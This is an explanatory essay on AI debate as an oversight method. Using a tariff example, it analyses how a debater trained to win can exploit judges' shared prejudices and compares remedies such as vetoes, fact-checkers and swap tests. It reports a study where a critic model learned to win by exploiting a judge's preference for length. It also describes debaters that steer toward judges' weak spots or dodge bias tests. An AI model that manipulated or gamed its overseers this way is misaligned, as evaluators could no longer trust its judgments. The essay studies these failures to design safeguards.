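A speech with fewer attacks can be harder to rebut. If attacks lose force with repetition, A's best speech has two attacks, worth 5.5 points together, and eight sentences of evidence, worth 16. Debater B could use one sentence for rebuttal and still have 18 points of evidence. To win, B's rebuttal would have to remove more than 3.5 of the 5.5 points, or about 64% of the value of two attacks that the judges may barely have noticed.

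### Fighting one enemy with another

Debater B can't easily use A's villain, but instead of rebutting A, it can attack a villain of its own, such as the executives of domestic panel factories who would profit from the tariff. Suppose both camps dislike these executives as much as they dislike the manufacturer, so that attacking them also earns 3 points a sentence.

| Debater B's ten sentences | B's own points | Share of A's attack that B must remove to win |
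|---|---|---|
| Seven of evidence, three of rebuttal | 14 | Over 53% |
| Seven attacks on the executives, three of rebuttal | 21 | Over 30% |
| Ten attacks on the executives | 30 | Any at all (with none, a draw) |

Rebuttal is better for B than another attack only if each sentence of it takes more than 3 points off A, because a sentence of attack would earn B 3 points. Otherwise both debaters will attack, and the judges will read twenty sentences about villains. Neither debater gains from this, since they would also have drawn with ten sentences of evidence each. But if only one of them switched to evidence, that debater would lose 30 to 20.

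An experiment on mathematics problems shows that an opponent can help the judge but, like the first debater, can also learn to exploit it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained one model to play both a solver and a critic who argued that the solver was wrong, with a weaker AI model as the judge. Without the critic, the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as training went on. Adding the critic kept the judge's performance up for much longer and raised the solver's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%.

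In early trials, the critic had no word limit. Its replies grew longer, and it soon won almost every exchange because the judge favoured length. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default unless something restricts them. A limit of up to 150 words solved the problem but left critics less room to explain themselves. A computer can easily enforce a word limit, but it can't so easily count common-enemy appeals, which also fit within 150 words.

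Giving B more turns might help, but the evidence is mixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a weaker judge was exploited faster, and that an extra round of debate made up for this. But *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that on coding and logic problems, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In five comparisons in the underlying paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judges' error rates with and without the later rounds differed by about a percentage point or less.

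Naming the tactic may work better than arguing against it. In the slanted debates about detective stories, Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so nobody pointed out the slant. Fewer than a third of judges correctly spotted which side was slanted, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Debater B could try to help more judges notice the slant by saying, "My opponent wants you to vote against a company, not for a policy." But the judges who noticed it on their own may just have been more careful readers.

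### Judges who start with the wrong belief

There is better evidence on whether debate helps people who start with a bias. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true, such as that home-made cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. Researchers had already checked the claims against scientific papers.

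In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In the others, the judge heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. This arrangement is called consultancy, and researchers use it as a baseline for debate. The figures are the percentages of correct answers:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
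|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges' accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy. The advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics could be due to chance.

The table shows that debate improved both groups by about 7 points. Its advantage over consultancy was smaller for sceptics because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics better. When the adviser argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned it in about 60% of sessions and sceptics in 39%. Perhaps the sceptics were less inclined to trust a lone expert.

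Debate brought people with opposing views to nearly the same level of accuracy, which is encouraging for cross-group scoring. The debaters argued mostly by citing conflicting evidence, and rarely told stories or tried to build rapport. But nobody had trained them to win, so they had no chance to learn which other tactics worked.

Carro and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments so that about half the judges began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy by about 16 points, while consultancy did not improve it. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones worked better still, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

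Weaker AI judges corrected themselves less reliably. With no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% before the debate to 90% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. Claude judges with a true belief went from 91% to 93%, so debate seems to have moved both groups further toward the beliefs they already held. Increasing the number of AI judges from three to seven made no significant difference, and when most of a panel held the same false belief, a majority vote preserved the error.

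Both studies used questions with factual answers and judges who disagreed at the start, and neither tested a bias that every judge shared. When a sceptic heard a good argument for the mainstream view, half the panel already held that view. If every judge dislikes the foreign manufacturer, Debater B has to argue for a view that no one on the panel holds.

### A limited veto

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute, suggests giving the opposing debater more power. One debater, Alice, tries to establish a claim, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. The debate breaks the claim into smaller questions for people to answer. If people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of the questions, Bob may overrule that fraction of their answers. In theory, with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can then win only if her argument survives whichever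 answers Bob overrules.

In the tariff debate, B could veto the question "Does this company deserve our business?" and let the judges' answers about prices and jobs stand. It is hard to decide how many vetoes to allow. If judges' dislike of foreign companies misleads them on 2% of the questions they normally see, a debater trained to win will steer towards those questions. They might then make up half the debate, and B would soon run out of vetoes. The post gives this warning about debaters in general.

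A reader of the post also asked how to measure ε when many questions have no known answers. The suggestion in reply was to raise ε until the method stopped producing useful work, then lower it a little. That is a reasonable way to tune a research tool, but a panel on the tariff would still have no idea how biased it was.

### Judges from the blamed group

The organisers could instead recruit judges from among the people A blames. Under the minimum scoring rule, A would then have to drop any attack that lost it the support of the manufacturer's workers.

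Unfortunately, a third panel with an equal say also gets a veto over the policy. Suppose half the judges in each camp favour the tariff on its merits, but only 5% of the workers on the third panel do, because it threatens their jobs. Each debater's reward is the lowest share won on any panel, so A earns 5% and B earns 50%, the lowest of 50%, 50% and 95%. Better evidence could do little for A, since the workers may understand it and still prefer to keep their jobs.

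A more workable version would ask the workers only whether the description of them was accurate and fair, not who won, and A would lose points whenever most of them said it was not. In the ten-sentence speech, a penalty of just over 1 point per attack would make evidence the better choice. The workers might still object to true charges, such as the claim that their government once held up shipments. A neutral person would have to settle those disputes, which would add expense and give that person a good deal of power.

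These judges would also be hard to recruit. The workers may live abroad and speak another language, and executives will not read transcripts for a few dollars. The organisers couldn't start recruiting until after the speeches, when they would know whom the debaters had blamed.

A trained debater would respond by blaming people who are hard to find, such as "the people at the top", who have no membership list and most of whom would deny belonging to the group. So this remedy works best against attacks on a definite group, especially a vulnerable one, and could push debaters towards blaming vaguer groups.

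### More than one axis of disagreement

A panel can be divided in ways other than left and right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) looked for another division among Community Notes users, using 212.9 million ratings by about 1.07 million of them. They added a second viewpoint scale to the platform's rating formula, with the term g_u·g_n alongside the existing f_u·f_n.

The second scale made predictions of unseen ratings about 6% more accurate, while a third added almost nothing. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first scale as left against right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine had the most extreme positions on it. When they estimated users' positions from other topics alone, a second scale still helped to predict how those users would rate notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine. The second scale therefore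 reflects a difference among users and not just the subject of the notes, although the test couldn't confirm that the difference was trust.

Disagreement on the second scale went with a much lower chance of publication. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided users politically, X published 71.5% of those that divided users least on the second scale and 11.7% of those that divided them most. The existing rule therefore already blocks many such notes, since a note that half its raters dislike ends up with a low overall score. (Some of them may also just have been worse notes.)

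For a debate, the organisers could divide each camp into people who trust institutions and people who don't, and take the minimum of all four groups. In invented points for each sentence, with each camp half trusting and half distrusting:

| Sentence in Debater A's speech | Trusting judges in either camp | Distrusting judges in either camp | Minimum of two camps | Minimum of four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
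| An attack on "the people at the top" | −2 | 8 | 3 | −2 |
| A government estimate of jobs saved | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| An attack on the foreign manufacturer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Taking the minimum of the two camps' scores hides the disagreement over elites because that disagreement exists inside both camps. If each camp is split along it, the anti-elite appeal no longer raises a debater's score. The split works even when the villain is too vague for judges from the blamed group to be a safeguard. But it also makes the government estimate useless to a debater, because distrusting judges ignore it, and it does not weaken the attack on the manufacturer.

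In the additive model, each new axis turns some shared bias into bias that differs between groups, which the minimum can limit. Whatever the groups still share stays in the score, and it can be justified. Nearly everyone dislikes scammers, for example, and with good reason. In the Community Notes data, X published 27.2% of notes about scams, more than on any other topic measured, and only 6.7% of notes about immigration. Adding axes can't show whether shared hostility toward a foreign manufacturer is also justified.

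Adding axes also makes the minimum less reliable, because each one doubles the number of groups, so five would produce 32. With 100 judges in each group and opinion evenly split in all of them, chance alone would bring the lowest result down to about 47% on average with two groups, 45% with four and 40% with 32. Someone must also decide where to divide people on each axis. Andreou and Sirivianos found that active users formed two clusters on the left–right scale but were spread continuously along the other, so any line between "trusting" and "distrusting" would be arbitrary.

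### A separate check of facts and relevance

The organisers could have people check the speeches for fairness instead of inferring it from votes. Before the judges saw a speech, checkers who don't vote on the tariff would remove any sentence that was false or irrelevant to the question, since truth and relevance are two of the conditions for a fair appeal. They would catch "they are laughing at us", which every panel of judges so far might let through.

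The checkers can deter attacks without catching all of them. Suppose they remove a share q of A's attacks. An attack that is worth 3 points if it survives is then worth 3 × (1 − q) on average, so evidence, at 2 points, becomes the better choice once q exceeds a third. False alarms raise that threshold. If the checkers also wrongly remove 20% of the evidence, a sentence of evidence is worth 1.6 points on average, and they must catch more than about 47% of the attacks.

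Directing judges' attention to evidence has some indirect support. In the detective debates, judges who cited physical evidence to explain their decision were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons, though the first group may have been better at the task anyway. Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing checklists from courtrooms, where they have helped make different judges' decisions more consistent. Debate judges could rate the support for each claim, the logic and the replies to objections before choosing a winner, but nobody has yet shown that this makes them more accurate.

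Checkers may share the judges' dislike of the manufacturer, so one precaution is to split them into two groups. One group would see the names and verify the facts. The other would see "a foreign supplier" instead of the company's name and decide only whether the charge mattered. An AI checker would cost less, but the one that looked for manipulative cues in Gemini's replies often disagreed with people on difficult cases.

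Debater A could adapt by putting the appeal and the evidence in the same sentence, as in "Eighty per cent of our panels come from a rival that would love to see us in the dark." The checkers can't remove that sentence without losing a relevant fact, so they would have to edit it. Editing every loaded phrase would probably also remove legitimate appeals to what people value. A could also spend all ten sentences on the shipments that the manufacturer's government held up. Each sentence might be true and relevant, but together they could make one incident seem like the only thing worth considering.

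### The swap test

A swap test is meant to measure the bias directly. The organisers prepare two versions of the same speech that differ only in whom it blames. The panels come from a rival country in one version and from an ally in the other. The price rise, the jobs saved and the record of delayed shipments are the same in both. Each judge reads only one version.

Suppose that, in each camp, 57% of judges side with Debater A when the speech names the rival and 50% do when it names the ally. Cross-group scoring would not detect a problem with either result, because the camps agree perfectly. But the 7-point gap suggests that some judges are responding to the name.

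The organisers need enough judges to tell such a gap from chance. The usual formula for the number in each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.57 and 0.50. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that the test will report a gap in only 5% of cases where none exists. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test will detect a real 7-point gap four times out of five. Filling in the numbers gives

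n = 7.84 × (0.2451 + 0.2500) / 0.0049 ≈ 792.

That is about 800 judges per version in each camp, or 3,200 in all. Even then, the chance of detecting the gap in both camps is only 64% (0.8 × 0.8). Detecting a smaller gap of 3 points would require about 4,350 judges per version in each camp, or over 17,000 in all.

Recruiting 3,200 people for every debate in a training run is impractical, but that many people could judge 400 debates, with two judges from each camp for each version. This would show whether a debater generally relies on its choice of villain, but not which of its speeches do. That is enough for an audit before the debater is used.

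Organisers with more resources could build the test into the reward by taking the minimum across versions as well as camps. Debater A would then earn 50% instead of 57%, and would gain nothing from the rival's unpopularity. This extends cross-group scoring, since an argument would have to work against every target as well as for every camp.

### What a changed name also changes

The test assumes that changing the name doesn't change the judges' other beliefs. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, explain that this assumption often fails because people who are told one new detail of a scenario revise their beliefs about other details. For instance, describing a country as a democracy affects where people think it is.

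A judge who reads that the panels come from an ally may assume that the supply is safer, that the factories treat workers better and that the two countries would settle a dispute quickly. Some of these assumptions are reasonable. If half of the 7-point gap comes from a sensible estimate of the risk, removing the whole gap would penalize Debater A for a fair argument.

Stating the facts in both versions helps. The speech could say that each supplier has delayed shipments once in ten years, and that independent experts rate the risk of another delay as equal. But Dafoe and colleagues found that specifying such details corrects people's beliefs only about those details and closely related ones. The judges might still assume that the rival would spend its profits on weapons. The swap test is therefore better at showing that the name affects the judges' decisions than at showing how much it should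 affect them.

In some speeches, it is also hard to swap one country for another. Judges who know where their country's panels come from will not believe a version that names somewhere else, so the organisers may have to use invented countries, which arouse weaker feelings. A debater trained against the test would have a reason to make swapping harder, and could do so by tying each attack to an event that involved only one country or by not naming anyone. It could also look for attacks that work equally well against all foreigners, since swapping a rival for an ally will not detect a dislike of both. To detect that dislike, the organisers would need one version that blames a domestic company and another that blames nobody.

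### Training on swapped topics

AI developers can already train a model to treat matching political topics from the left and the right alike. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared how models respond to 50 such pairs, including Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. They gave a model the same instruction for both topics in a pair, such as to criticise each one. An AI judge looked for differences in framing, using a list of 38 manipulative techniques, and a second score measured how helpful the answers were.

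The second score is necessary because a model could be consistent by being equally evasive about everything. In training, the reward on the framing prompts was highest when an answer fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and useless answers received no reward. Training on about 1,000 prompts raised the small model Qwen3-14B from 20.9% to 61.5% on consistent framing and from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness. The best of the larger commercial models scored 47.4% and 87.6%. On a separate set of paired political requests, training raised Qwen3-14B's even-handedness score from 82% to 98%.

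The method has the advantage of needing no human judges, but it examines a model's words rather than people's reactions to them, which the swap test examines. It also targets a different fault, partisan asymmetry in how a model treats left-wing and right-wing topics, which cross-group scoring already discourages. A model could get a perfect score for consistent framing even if it blamed the foreign manufacturer whenever it wrote about solar panels, whether for a left-wing or right-wing cause.

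Different pairs would bring the approach closer to the present problem. Developers could ask the model to describe the same shipment delay as caused by a rival and then by an ally, or the same factory closure as ordered by a foreign owner and then by a domestic one. Phan and colleagues expect their approach to extend to other kinds of manipulation if developers can reliably get a model to produce them. Developers could use the swap test on people to find which names change their verdicts, then train on pairs built from those names.

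Phan and colleagues warn that a model inherits any slant in the examples that define the middle. A midpoint between a hostile account of the manufacturer and a mildly critical one would still be unfair to it. They also argue that someone who hates cats isn't biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. By that standard, a debater that smeared allies, rivals and domestic firms equally could count as unbiased. Its training would also need to reward it for making its case without casting anyone as a villain.
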